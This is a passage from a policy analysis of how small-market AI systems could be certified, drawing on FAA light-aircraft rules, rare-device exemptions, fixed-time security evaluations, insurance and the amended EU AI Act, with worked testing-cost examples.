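Limiting the number of units works for implants, because each one goes into one patient, but not for software, because one copy can serve many users. A single copy of the health assistant serves 5,000 people, and one copy of the adviser could answer questions from one dairy or all 60. An exemption for AI would have to limit the number of users or uses instead.

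| Rule for devices | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| A limit on patients with the condition, or on new cases | A yearly limit on users or uses, which the software itself enforces |
| Similar devices count as one type | All of a developer's products for the same task count together |
| No comparable device on the market | No fully tested product does the job |
| A hospital committee approves use | A committee independent of the developer approves use, and can switch the system off |
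| The label says that effectiveness is unproven | The screen says what nobody has tested |
| Incident and sales reports | Reports of harm, near misses and number of uses |
| The FDA can withdraw the exemption if a comparable device wins full approval | The exemption expires, and the developer has a plan for existing users |

If the system runs on the developer's servers, a program can count every use and refuse any beyond the limit, which is easier than tracking implants through hospitals. But if the weights are on customers' computers, anyone with access can copy them, so nobody can be sure of the count. A regulator could reasonably offer the exemption only to systems that run on a server it can inspect.

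The on-screen warning would give buyers information they often can't get. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* cites an evaluation in which only about half of FDA-authorised AI devices had a publicly reported study of clinical performance.

The limit on profit is not worth copying for AI systems. Enforcing it requires knowing what a product costs to make. An accountant can work that out for an implant, but a developer that builds five products on one rented model can divide its costs among them almost as it likes. A limit on uses already keeps the exemption from becoming an easy route to a mass market.

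How high should the limit be? By the 3/n rule, if a system has passed n clean tests and the regulator allows k harmful failures a year, the limit on uses should be

N = k × n/3

If the adviser has passed 300 tests on opening pipework and the regulator accepts one dangerous answer a year, the adviser may answer up to 100 pipework questions a year, enough for ten dairies.

The limit reduces total harm but not the risk to each technician at those ten dairies. Each technician asks about ten pipework questions a year. If 1% of the answers are dangerous and, as before, one dangerous answer in 100 is fatal, a technician's risk of death is at HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 a year. The developer therefore needs at least 300 clean tests even if it has only one customer.

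The limit could rise by a third a year if an engineer grades every real answer about pipework and finds none dangerous, because each year's answers count as further tests. If the model never changed, the limit would reach 600 questions, enough for all 60 dairies, in the eighth year. The developer could instead run 1,500 more tests now for $7,500, or $125 per dairy.

AI differs most from implants in that a developer can usually get more test questions, while an implant maker can't find another 1,500 patients with a rare condition. A capped exemption makes the most sense for harms that test questions can't reveal, such as technicians misreading correct advice in a noisy plant room, because developers can learn how often these happen only from real use.

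## How light aircraft are certified

The exemptions for rare medical devices limit how many people are exposed to a product that has had little testing, whereas aviation regulators mostly limit what the owner may do with the aircraft. An American can build an aeroplane in a garage to a design that no authority has approved and legally fly it, but can't carry paying passengers.

### The safety continuum

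The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't expect the same level of safety from every aircraft, a policy it calls the safety continuum. When it rewrote Part 23, the design rules for aeroplanes with up to 19 passengers, the FAA (2016) described the continuum as a trade-off between how safe an aeroplane is and what that safety costs society. A crash can kill more people in a 19-seat aeroplane than in a two-seater, so the manufacturer of the larger one has to meet stricter standards. In return, its owner may use it in more ways.

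The table draws on the FAA's *Summary of MOSAIC Final Rule in Safety Continuum View* (2025). Amateur-built aircraft belong to the experimental group. Light-sport aircraft are small, factory-built aircraft used mainly for recreation and training.

| | Amateur-built | Light-sport, since July 2026 | Small type-certificated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design rules | None | Part 22 | Part 23 or similar |
| Who vouches for the design | Nobody | The manufacturer | The FAA |
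| Paying passengers | No | No | Yes, with exceptions |
| Paid aerial work | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flights over densely populated areas | No, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Exposure to risk | Very low or low | Low | Low or medium |

The last row rates the public's exposure. Amateur-built aircraft score lowest there, yet they are the most dangerous of the three to fly.

Part 23 has four levels, for aeroplanes with up to one, six, nine or 19 passengers. A union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, warned that manufacturers would limit the number of seats to avoid stricter rules, as some had done before. The FAA agreed that any graded system encourages this, but thought the lost profit from having fewer seats would discourage it. Software developers don't face this deterrent, because they can split one product into several small ones without losing customers.

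### One in a million to one in a billion

The FAA quantified the continuum in a nonbinding advisory circular, *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011). Engineers list the failure conditions, such as losing the main flight instruments in cloud, and sort them by severity. A catastrophic condition would probably kill several occupants, or kill or incapacitate the pilot. The limits below are the highest permitted probabilities per flight hour for each individual failure condition.

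| Class | Typical aeroplane | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 lb | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | C |
| II | Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 lb | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | C |
| III | Over 6,000 lb | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | B |
| IV | Commuter | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | A |

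The software level sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check the software, with A the strictest. The level given here is for a main system whose failure would be catastrophic.

The FAA worked out the Class I limit from accident records. In poor visibility, small single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of these. The FAA therefore expected system failures in a new design to cause no more than one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. It assumed that each aeroplane had about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives a limit of one per million flight hours for each condition.

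Someone who flies 100 hours a year in an aeroplane that only just meets this limit has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of dying because a system failed, which equals the upper limit that Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets for workers' risk of death. If a commuter aeroplane also had ten such conditions, a passenger who flew as often would face a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year.

Aeroplanes that carry fewer people face looser requirements, but none of these limits depends on how many aeroplanes of a type exist. A manufacturer that builds 20 must meet the same limit per hour as one that builds 2,000, so the limits are much closer to individual-risk targets than to total-harm ones.

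By the 3/n rule, using test flights to show that a failure rate is below one in a million per flight hour would take three million hours without a failure, and the FAA considers certification flights too small a sample to establish probabilities. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, and design the aeroplane so that no single failure is catastrophic. If two independent instruments each fail once in 1,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. For simple, conventional systems, the FAA accepts engineering judgement and a good service record.

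An AI developer can copy the rule about single failures. The program that recalculates the customs agent's declared values is a second instrument of this kind, as long as it doesn't depend on the same faulty invoice. The developer can't copy the calculation, because a language model has no parts with known failure rates, and two models may make the same mistake.

### Sharing the fixed cost, or removing it

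The old Part 23 prescribed designs in detail. As small aeroplanes became faster and more complex, the FAA added stricter rules for them, and manufacturers of simple aeroplanes had to follow some of those rules too. A new kind of engine or display often needed a special ruling from the FAA. The 2016 version instead states what a design must achieve. Manufacturers can show that a design does so by following a consensus standard, which is a technical document that industry, users and regulators write together and the FAA then accepts. The FAA examines a method closely the first time, and later applicants can use it without a special ruling.

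A shared design standard spreads the cost of deciding what to test, though each manufacturer still has to do the tests. The saving matters most for models that sell in small numbers. Manufacturers had produced 5,321 light-sport aircraft in over 200 models by January 2023, according to the FAA's proposal for new light-sport rules, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2023). That is fewer than 27 aircraft per model on average, and few manufacturers could afford to write a complete design standard alone at that volume.

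A mistake in a shared standard can also spread to many aircraft designs. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, told the FAA of a case in which consensus standards had not adequately protected against flutter, a vibration that can tear an aircraft apart. The FAA replied that its specialists, working with outside experts, should keep safety at least as high as before. Another commenter objected that the public might have to buy the standards from a private body.

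Equipment manufacturers can also spread the cost of an approval over many aircraft models. A supplemental type certificate is the FAA's approval of a change to an existing design, and one certificate can cover a list of models. Suppose approving a new display costs $500,000 and there are 200 aircraft of each model. The cost per aircraft is $2,500 if the certificate covers one model, but $50 if it covers 50 models and the longer list adds no tests. This works when engineers know which differences between models matter, such as panel space and electrical supply. An autopilot needs more testing on each model than a display does, because it steers the aircraft and models handle differently. The developer of the refrigeration adviser could likewise list the compressors the adviser covers, but would first have to find out which differences between compressors change its answers.

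The FAA demands less evidence for equipment that aircraft aren't required to carry. If an optional carbon monoxide detector stops working, the pilot is no worse off than before buying it. Since 2011, optional equipment hasn't had to work in all conditions, provided that it doesn't endanger the aircraft or interfere with required systems. In 2016, the FAA also made it easier to get approval to produce low-risk articles such as carbon monoxide detectors and weather displays.

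Manufacturers must still consider what happens when optional equipment gives a false reading. The AI refrigeration adviser is also optional, and a technician who gets no answer can open the manual. But its worst failure is a confident wrong answer, so its developer couldn't rely on the argument that a detector that stops working does no harm.

Experimental status removes most requirements for design evidence. Amateur-built aircraft face no rules on materials, structural strength or equipment, and are subject to operating limits instead. Builders save by having to produce less evidence, but they and anyone who flies with them bear most of the added risk.

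### When manufacturers vouch for themselves

Since 2004, the manufacturer of a light-sport aircraft has signed a statement of compliance instead of seeking FAA approval of the design. The manufacturer declares that the aircraft meets a named consensus standard and has passed ground and flight tests. The manufacturer also promises to monitor and correct safety faults, and to give the FAA access to its factory on request. An inspector examines each finished aircraft, but originally relied on the manufacturer's statement that the design met the standard.

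To check how well this worked, the FAA assessed 14 manufacturers between September 2008 and March 2009. It reported in a Federal Register notice (2012) that most of the facilities could not fully substantiate their statements. Some US companies had assembled aircraft shipped in pieces from abroad and declared themselves the manufacturer, although they could not do what they had promised in the statement. The FAA's *Light-Sport Aircraft Manufacturers Assessment* (2010) also found that many companies had inadequate quality control and did not sufficiently understand the standards they claimed to meet.

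In *Light-Sport FAQs*, the FAA supported critics of self-declaration by concluding that relying on a manufacturer's statement of compliance "is inadequate for certification purposes". Manufacturers complied least with the requirements to monitor and correct faults after sale, work that brings in no new customers. The FAA began regular audits. Some manufacturers that had fallen short later complied, but others did not.

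The manufacturers argued that the aircraft had a good safety record. AVweb quoted the chairman of their trade association, who said that senior FAA and NTSB officials were generally satisfied with it. Missing paperwork doesn't prove that an aircraft is unsafe, but a good record for one model is also weak evidence that it is safe. If 27 aircraft each fly 100 hours a year for ten years without a fatal system failure, the true rate could still be one in 9,000 hours. The FAA's Class I limit for all such failures together is one in 100,000 hours.

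The rules also cover what happens when a manufacturer closes. If a flight school's aircraft needs a major repair that the manual doesn't describe, another company may take over the design and supply the procedure. If none does, the owner must move the aircraft to experimental status, and the school can no longer charge for lessons in it. A similar rule could let a niche AI system keep running with fewer privileges after its developer closes.

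### MOSAIC and the 2026 standards

Despite the assessment, the FAA extended self-declaration to larger and faster aircraft in July 2025 through its MOSAIC rule, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025). The changes for pilots and maintenance took effect that October, and those for aircraft design on 24 July 2026.

| Limit for light-sport aeroplanes | Before | Under MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|
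| Weight | 1,320 lb (1,430 lb if it lands on water) | None |
| Seats | 2 | 4 |
| Top speed | 120 knots | 250 knots |
| Stall speed | 45 knots, flaps retracted | 61 knots, flaps extended |
| Engine | One piston engine | Any type and number |

Stall speed is the lowest speed at which the wings can hold the aeroplane up, so limiting it lets pilots land slowly. The weight limit had been a poor measure of danger because it discouraged manufacturers from using stronger structures and adding safety equipment. The FAA had already granted eleven exemptions from it. A regulator that graded AI systems by the size of the underlying model could make a similar mistake.

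The FAA justified MOSAIC partly by the safety record of light-sport aircraft. It also hoped to persuade people who might otherwise buy an experimental aircraft to choose a light-sport one (quoted in AIN, 2025). In its 2023 proposal, the FAA responded to the earlier assessment by requiring training for the employees who judge compliance and sign the statements, and this requirement took effect in July 2026. But under MOSAIC, owners no longer have to follow manufacturers' safety directives, though the FAA's own directives remain compulsory (FAA, *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC) Fact Sheet*).

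The FAA's acceptance of four sets of standards, for aeroplanes, gliders, gyroplanes and powered-lift aircraft, took effect on 16 July 2026, eight days before manufacturers needed them. AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards* reports that they cover subjects from structures and fuel systems to quality assurance and continued safety after sale. Other organisations may offer alternatives, but an FAA FAQ named a committee of the standards body ASTM as the only group writing such standards.

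"Simplified flight controls", which prevent loss of control under likely circumstances whatever the pilot does, are the part of the programme closest to AI. In July the FAA had not accepted any standard for them. The FAA's *Light-Sport Category Aircraft*, updated in October, lists the same four sets and no separate standard for these controls. Manufacturers can already declare that a wing is strong enough, but they have no accepted standard for showing that software can take over from a pilot.

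Some of the industry opposed MOSAIC. AEA and ARSA, trade associations for avionics and repair companies, argue in *Comments to FAA–2023–1377* (2024) that 30 years of simpler certification have not delivered what the FAA promised. Their members earn money from certified aircraft, but they have a point, because the FAA's figures for the 2016 rule ($3.9 million in costs and $27.8 million in safety benefits and savings) are forecasts.

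### What the accident rates show

The NTSB studied amateur-built aircraft in *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012). Plane & Pilot's *Amateur-Built Safety* gives the study's rates per flight hour, and Newsday's *Experimental amateur built aircraft involved in disproportionate rate of accidents, NTSB finds* gives the share of fatal accidents. The Australian figure comes from the ATSB's *Amateur-built aircraft Part 2*, and the light-sport comparison comes from the FAA's 2023 proposal.

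| Aircraft | Years | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US amateur-built and other general aviation | 2010 | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | 21.17 against 9.49 |
| US amateur-built | 2011 | Share of general aviation | Nearly 10% of aircraft, about 15% of accidents, 21% of fatal accidents |
| Australian amateur-built and similar factory-built | 1988–2010 | Accident rate | About three times as high |
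| US light-sport | Since 2011 | Fatal accident rate | Between amateur-built and similar certified aeroplanes |

US amateur-built aircraft had 2.2 times as many accidents per flight hour as the others. Per aircraft, the 2011 shares give a ratio of only about 1.6, presumably because owners fly amateur-built aircraft for fewer hours a year.

In its proposal on light-sport aircraft, the FAA compared three groups of aeroplanes, all with one piston engine and fixed landing gear, so the groups were at least mechanically similar. The proposal ranks the groups but leaves the rates to a separate document. The FAA concluded that its certification rules were as strict as it had intended. But differences in the groups' pilots or in the kinds of flying they did could produce the same ranking.

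Accidents clearly depend partly on the pilot. Wood (2012), in *NTSB: First flight of experimentals prone to accidents*, reports that 10 of the 102 owner-built aircraft that crashed in 2011 did so on their first flight. Of the 125 that crashed after being bought second-hand, 14 did so on the new owner's first flight. A design standard wouldn't teach a new owner how the aircraft handles. The NTSB also found that structural failures were uncommon, and that engine failure and loss of control were by far the most common kinds of accident. Better rules on fuel systems and engine installation might prevent some engine failures, so certification could still explain part of the difference.

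Meredith Holladay, co-owner of a Florida flight school, made a broader objection in a 2023 comment to the FAA, copied into the forum thread *Take action! MOSAIC Comment period*. She argued that pilot error causes most fatal accidents in every group, so the FAA had not shown that risk rises with an aircraft's capability. She counted the accident reports since 2004 that mentioned each kind of pilot's licence and divided them by the number of licence holders in 2022. She got 4.5% for sport pilots, who need less training, and 3.9% for private pilots. These figures can't show which group is safer because they don't account for the hours each group flew. But if pilots cause most accidents, accident rates are also a weak test of whether a manufacturer's declaration was true.

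### Did certification keep safety equipment out?

Light aircraft fly for decades, so their safety depends partly on the equipment owners add later. If approval makes a terrain warning device too expensive, owners will fly without one. An advisory committee of manufacturers and regulators told the FAA that prescriptive certification was a major barrier to fitting safety equipment in existing aircraft. The FAA had acted on a similar concern in 1999, when it introduced the four classes of failure limits.

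The trade-off depends on how many owners buy the device. Suppose a fleet has a accidents per million flight hours that the device is meant to prevent. The device prevents a share b of them, its own failures cause d accidents per million hours, and a share s of the fleet has it. The number of accidents it prevents per million hours, across the whole fleet, is

s × (ab − d)

In this invented example, strict approval makes the device almost perfect but so expensive that only a tenth of owners buy it.

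| | Accidents it could prevent (a) | Share prevented (b) | Accidents it causes (d) | Owners who buy it (s) | Net accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict approval | 10 | 50% | 0.001 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Easier approval | 10 | 50% | 1 | 60% | 2.4 |
| Easier approval, safer fleet | 1 | 50% | 1 | 60% | −0.3 |

Easier approval prevents almost five times as many accidents as it causes in a dangerous fleet, but it causes more than it prevents in a fleet that was already safe.

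The FAA believes that aviation resembles the second row. The 2011 circular cites a study of Capstone, a demonstration programme for new cockpit electronics in Alaska, which found fewer accidents and a significant safety benefit. It adds that the equipment would have been too expensive without the four classes, especially for small aeroplanes. It also cites a pilots' association study, which found that electronic displays dramatically improved some aspects of safety.

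That is decent evidence that the equipment helps, but weaker evidence that certification costs had kept it out. The FAA was judging its own policy, and the circular doesn't compare sales with and without the change. The NTSB's 2010 study of electronic displays was less favourable, finding that light aircraft with these displays had fewer accidents than those with conventional instruments but a higher rate of fatal accidents.

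The FAA's 2016 rule tightened the requirements on loss of control and icing while making others more flexible. The adviser's test plan follows the same principle by concentrating on pipework questions.

For niche AI, the trade-off depends on what people would use instead. The health assistant's users may resemble the dangerous fleet, because some of them would otherwise turn to an untested chatbot. The dairies are closer to the safe fleet, since they have manuals and an engineer.

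### What niche AI lacks

AI systems can also be graded fairly well by who is exposed to the risk and whether they chose it. The freight firm resembles an amateur builder, since it chose to build the agent and bears most of the harm from the agent's mistakes. The health assistant is more like an aircraft with passengers, because its users can't inspect it and may be asking on behalf of a child. The dairies fall in between because their technicians understand ammonia but didn't choose the adviser. Their employer did, and neighbours who could breathe in leaked ammonia had no say.

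Aviation also depends on people and institutions that a niche AI product usually doesn't have.

Even a sport pilot must fly at least 20 hours and pass a practical test. Under MOSAIC, before pilots command an aircraft with simplified flight controls, they also need training on that specific model. Ammonia technicians have training in their trade, but probably none in recognising when a language model is wrong. The health assistant's users have neither kind of training. The first-flight accidents suggest that a developer should supervise each new dairy's first few weeks with the adviser, however long other dairies have used it.

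The NTSB examined every US accident in 2011 that involved an amateur-built aircraft, and could compare the totals with the size of the fleet and the hours it flew. No comparable body investigates wrong answers from niche AI systems, which also makes it hard to set targets the way the FAA did. Suppose that across the 60 dairies, one technician is seriously injured every two years while opening pipework, and a wrong instruction causes a tenth of these injuries. The dairies would need 200 years of records to count ten such cases.

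An aircraft design mostly stays as the manufacturer tested it, and a major alteration needs authorisation from the manufacturer or someone else the FAA accepts. A rented AI model, however, can change without any action by those renting it.

Manufacturers of more than 200 light-sport models could use one family of standards because their aircraft have wings, engines and fuel systems in common. Niche AI products have less in common, though many use the same few general models. The European standard on quality management, announced in August 2026, sets out how a developer should organise its work, but it sets no limit on how often an AI adviser may wrongly tell a technician that a pipe is empty.

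## Choosing an assurance scheme for a small-market AI system

The developer of a niche AI system usually has to combine several partial assurance schemes, because as of late 2026 none covers such systems from design to retirement. A manufacturer of two-seat aeroplanes, by contrast, can look up which rules apply to it. The table compares the main AI schemes by what sets their fixed cost, who pays, what evidence they produce, and how they tend to fail.

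| Scheme | What sets the fixed cost | Who pays | Evidence that remains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration against a standard | The standard's tests and paperwork | The developer | Whatever the developer keeps on file | Nobody checks the file |
| Duties on the upstream developer | Testing the general model | All the model's customers, through its price | Tests of the model | Nobody tests the actual task |
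| Subsidised independent testing | The tester's hours | A public body, at least in part | An outsider's results for the product | The money runs out, or reaches few products |
| Reusable assurance-case template | Expert hours to fill it in | The developer, once somebody has written the template | An organised argument | People fill it in like a form |
| Evaluation in a fixed number of days | The number of days | Whoever requests it | What an evaluator found in that time | The days run out too early |
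| Insurance | The insurer's assessment | The developer, through the premium | The assessment and, later, claims | The premium ignores testing |

Placing safety duties on developers of general models spreads the cost across the most products. If a company spends $10 million testing a general model and 10,000 products use it, the cost is $1,000 per product. But that testing doesn't cover questions specific to a small market, such as questions about ammonia.

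### Declarations and templates

Self-declaration is cheap to run, but most of the light-aircraft factories that the FAA assessed in 2008 and 2009 could not fully back up their declarations. AI developers also lack the right standards, because the first European one covers only how a developer organises its work. The dairies' trade association could write a short product standard, for instance requiring a system to answer 1,800 pipework questions without giving a dangerous answer. Until it does, a buyer should ask for the number of tests, the failures and the model version along with the declaration.

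Templates reduce the work of writing an assurance case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides templates for claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. It also includes patterns for recurring problems, such as arguing that a system is no worse than existing practice when nobody has a reliable set of right answers. If a template cuts the writing from 40 hours to 15, it saves $3,750 at $150 an hour, or about $63 per dairy, but it doesn't reduce the cost of testing.

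A well-organised assurance case can also be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had become largely a paperwork exercise, because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. A developer who has used a popular general model for years could easily make the same assumption about the model.

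Lee and colleagues also warn that a supplier may update the model without notice, so a template for small developers should include fields for the exact model version and an expiry date.

### Evaluation in a fixed number of days

In conventional certification, the applicant pays for however much work the evaluation turns out to need. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, takes six months to a year on average. Many firms in a 2021 survey had opted out because of the cost, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

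France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, offers a certificate called the CSPN that limits the evaluator's time and labour in advance. According to ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023), a trial began in 2008 with a basic allowance of 20 person-days, which ANSSI raised to 25 in 2011, not counting work on cryptography. ANSSI made the allowance flexible in 2018, and the maximum has been 60 person-days since January 2023.

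The sponsor, who requests and pays for the evaluation, first writes a "security target" describing what the product protects, which attackers it should resist and which functions the evaluation will cover. ANSSI reviews the target and can refuse it. A laboratory that ANSSI has approved for that technology then checks that the product works as the target describes and tests how well its protections work. The laboratory doesn't fully check other active functions, but it considers whether an attacker could get in through them. ANSSI validates the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue a certificate.

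The sponsor decides whether ANSSI publishes the certification report, so a buyer should ask to see it. A customer can follow the evaluation as an observer if the sponsor proposes it and ANSSI agrees. This would suit the dairies' trade association, which could send one engineer on behalf of all 60 dairies.

The European standards bodies have since published a general version of this approach as EN 17640. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), each certification scheme sets the tasks, the number of days for them, and whether the developer or an outsider does the work. The scheme must also add technical requirements for its own kind of product, because the standard contains none. EVS's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2026) lists an amended edition, valid from July 2026. The standard covers cybersecurity,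 so somebody would have to adapt it before using it to judge whether an AI adviser's answers are safe.

For the adviser, 25 days at $150 an hour would cost $30,000, or $500 per dairy, and 60 days would cost $1,200 per dairy. An expert who takes two minutes per answer can grade 240 a day. After d days of grading without a dangerous answer, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

3/(240d) = 1/(80d)

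Reaching the limit of one failure in 600 pipework questions therefore takes seven and a half days. The full plan of 2,160 tests takes nine days, which leaves 16 of the 25 days for checking the manuals, trying to trick the adviser and writing the report.

But the evaluation ends when the days run out, even if the evidence is too weak. With only three days of grading, the adviser could still give two or three dangerous answers about pipework a year. The certificate should state the bound the evaluator reached, so that "passed" doesn't hide this risk. A developer could also write a target that leaves out pipework. ANSSI's eligibility rules cover targets that are misleading or don't represent how people use the product, and a scheme for AI would need a similar rule.

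### A cheap baseline

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme costs the smallest firms only a few hundred pounds. A firm answers questions about five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, timely software updates, access control, and malware protection. An outside body reviews the answers. A stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on tests.

The UK government has said that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Firms that volunteer for a certificate are probably more careful to begin with, so the protections may not account for the whole difference. Still, few assurance schemes have any claims data.

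One short list suits both a dairy and a law firm because attackers use the same few methods against everybody. AI systems fail in more varied ways, but a baseline for small developers could cover precautions that nearly all of them need:

- a named model version, with automatic upgrades turned off
- access only to the data and tools the task requires
- a record of what the system answered or did
- a fixed set of tests, rerun after every change
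- a named person who can switch the system off.

An outsider could check these in a few hours. None of them shows that the adviser's answers are right, so a certificate for the baseline should not include the word "safe".

### What insurance can add

Insurance makes it more likely that an injured person gets paid when the developer has few assets. It also makes the developer pay for the risk every year, through the premium.

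Suppose the adviser gives one dangerous answer a year, one in 100 of these is fatal, and a death leads to a $2 million claim. The expected cost of claims is $20,000 a year, or $333 per dairy, before the insurer adds its own costs. If $10,000 of extra testing halves the failure rate, and the insurer halves that part of the premium, the testing pays for itself in a year. But if the insurer charges every developer the same premium, testing doesn't lower it, and the developer may test less because somebody else will pay for the damage.

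Motor insurers can use data from thousands of accidents to learn which drivers cost more. At the rate above, there would be one death a century at the dairies, so the insurer would have to base the premium on test results, which a small developer lacks. Insurance therefore works best alongside an outside evaluation.

In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London that pays out when an AI system performs worse than expected. Other insurers are limiting their cover for AI, and since January 2026 US insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A small developer should check its existing policy for such an exclusion before relying on it.

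### Do the Singapore and UK programmes reach small markets?

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which continues a 2025 pilot, reaches some small-market systems. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total appears to combine the pilot's 17 applications with the latest 13.

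Several of the latest 13 applications probably have few users. One is a voicebot that trains students at a medical school, and another answers legal research questions for the Singapore Academy of Law. Testers tried a Thai technology company's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters, which is the kind of testing the health assistant needs. But many of the participants are large institutions with staff to spare. Thirteen new applications in about a year is also very few, and the foundation does not report who paid for the tests.

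In May 2026, Singapore announced a programme to accredit AI testers. It could help small buyers in particular, because a buyer such as a dairy has no way of judging whether a testing firm is competent. The testers may pass on the cost of accreditation in their fees.

The UK government has also concentrated on assessors. It considered certifying them, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with the assessors themselves because standards for AI assurance are still immature, and certifying methods can be slow and too expensive for small firms. A consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what information assessors need from their clients.

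This could eventually give small developers better assessors, but it doesn't pay for assessments, and the roadmap leaves out certification of AI products. An £11 million fund for new assurance methods mainly targets the risks of highly capable AI. The same money would pay for roughly 1,300 rounds of testing at the Singapore pilot's typical 75 hours each. New methods may help more people in the long run, but the 60 dairies need somebody to test their current adviser.

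### Which developer should the law regulate?

Williams and colleagues compare three ways for governments to deal with the risks of modified general models.

A government could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by making them register, test their modified models and report incidents. The regulator could then act against dangerous modifications. The objection is that there are thousands of these developers, and regulation is disproportionately expensive for small ones. Some would leave the market and others would ignore the rules. A developer with limited access to a model may also be unable to find the risks it is supposed to control.

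A government could instead make upstream developers responsible. They might have to test how modifications weaken a model's safeguards, vet customers before allowing fine-tuning, or leave a safety margin for likely modifications. But they can't predict every modification and might forbid useful ones to protect themselves. Many of these duties are also impractical once the weights are public.

The third option is to rely on liability and voluntary guidance. This adds the least regulation, but courts usually act only after somebody has been hurt. The victim must then show that the developer was careless, even though the developer has most of the information. Developers can also ignore the guidance.

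Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now, and duties for upstream developers that account for modifications to their models. They would add duties for downstream developers only if monitoring shows a need. Those duties would apply when the original model is already regulated and the downstream developer either has knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or has other reasons to expect an unacceptable risk.

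Such a rule suits cases where someone removes a powerful model's safeguards against helping people make weapons. It would probably miss the refrigeration adviser, whose developer never meant to weaken any safeguards and whose worst failure is confidently giving a wrong instruction. Workplace safety law and liability fit that danger better. A duty on the upstream developer to share known weaknesses would help the adviser's developer most, because the upstream developer can write them down once for every product that uses the model.

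### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

EU law places duties on both kinds of developer. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act's heaviest duties still apply to high-risk systems, but they now start later.

From 2 December 2027, these duties cover systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. From 2 August 2028, they also cover AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, if the product needs outside assessment and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component of it. The EU postponed the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

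Many niche systems are probably not high-risk under the Act. The customs agent does a private firm's paperwork, which is not on the Act's high-risk list, and the adviser gives advice but is not part of a machine. The adviser might count as a safety component if a compressor manufacturer built it into a control panel, because the amended Act includes any component whose failure would endanger people's health. The EU has moved the detailed requirements for AI in machinery to its machinery law. The health assistant could well be a medical device if it recommends doses to individual patients.

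**Self-assessment or a notified body.** Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need a notified body. For products such as medical devices, the product's own law decides who does the assessment. If that law lets manufacturers assess themselves because they have followed harmonised standards, they can now do so only if they also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those exist, a small manufacturer can't use this option.

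**Relief for smaller firms.** A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets. The amendments to the EU AI Act extend several SME benefits to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

| Relief | Who gets it |
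|---|---|
| A simplified form for technical documents, which notified bodies must accept | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| A quality management system in proportion to the firm's size | All developers, but especially SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Simplified versions of some parts of that system | SMEs without partner or linked companies |
| A lower maximum for fines | SMEs and small mid-caps |

All of this relief depends on the size of the firm, even though the problem comes from the size of the market. A hospital group with 3,000 staff gets none of it for a high-risk tool that serves 200 patients, while a 20-person company whose recruitment software screens a million applicants a year gets all of it. A law can measure the market instead, as the US exemption for rare medical devices does by using the number of patients with the condition. Lawmakers may still prefer to measure the firm because its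 size is easier to check and less likely to jump after launch. The EU could offer the simplified form to any developer whose system affects fewer than a set number of people a year, and withdraw it if the number passes that limit.

The relief is meant to reduce paperwork while still requiring the same evidence. Even the smallest firm must keep the rigour needed to comply, and the simplified quality system must not lower the level of protection. Whether small firms save much will depend on the Commission's form and guidelines.

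**When a modifier becomes the provider.** The Act calls the organisation responsible for a system its provider. Under Article 25, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows with the changes marked, another organisation takes over that role if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
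- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The health assistant's developer could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system just by writing prompts that turn a general chatbot into a medical product. Providers of general models have separate duties. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies such a model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which is far more than typical fine-tuning uses.

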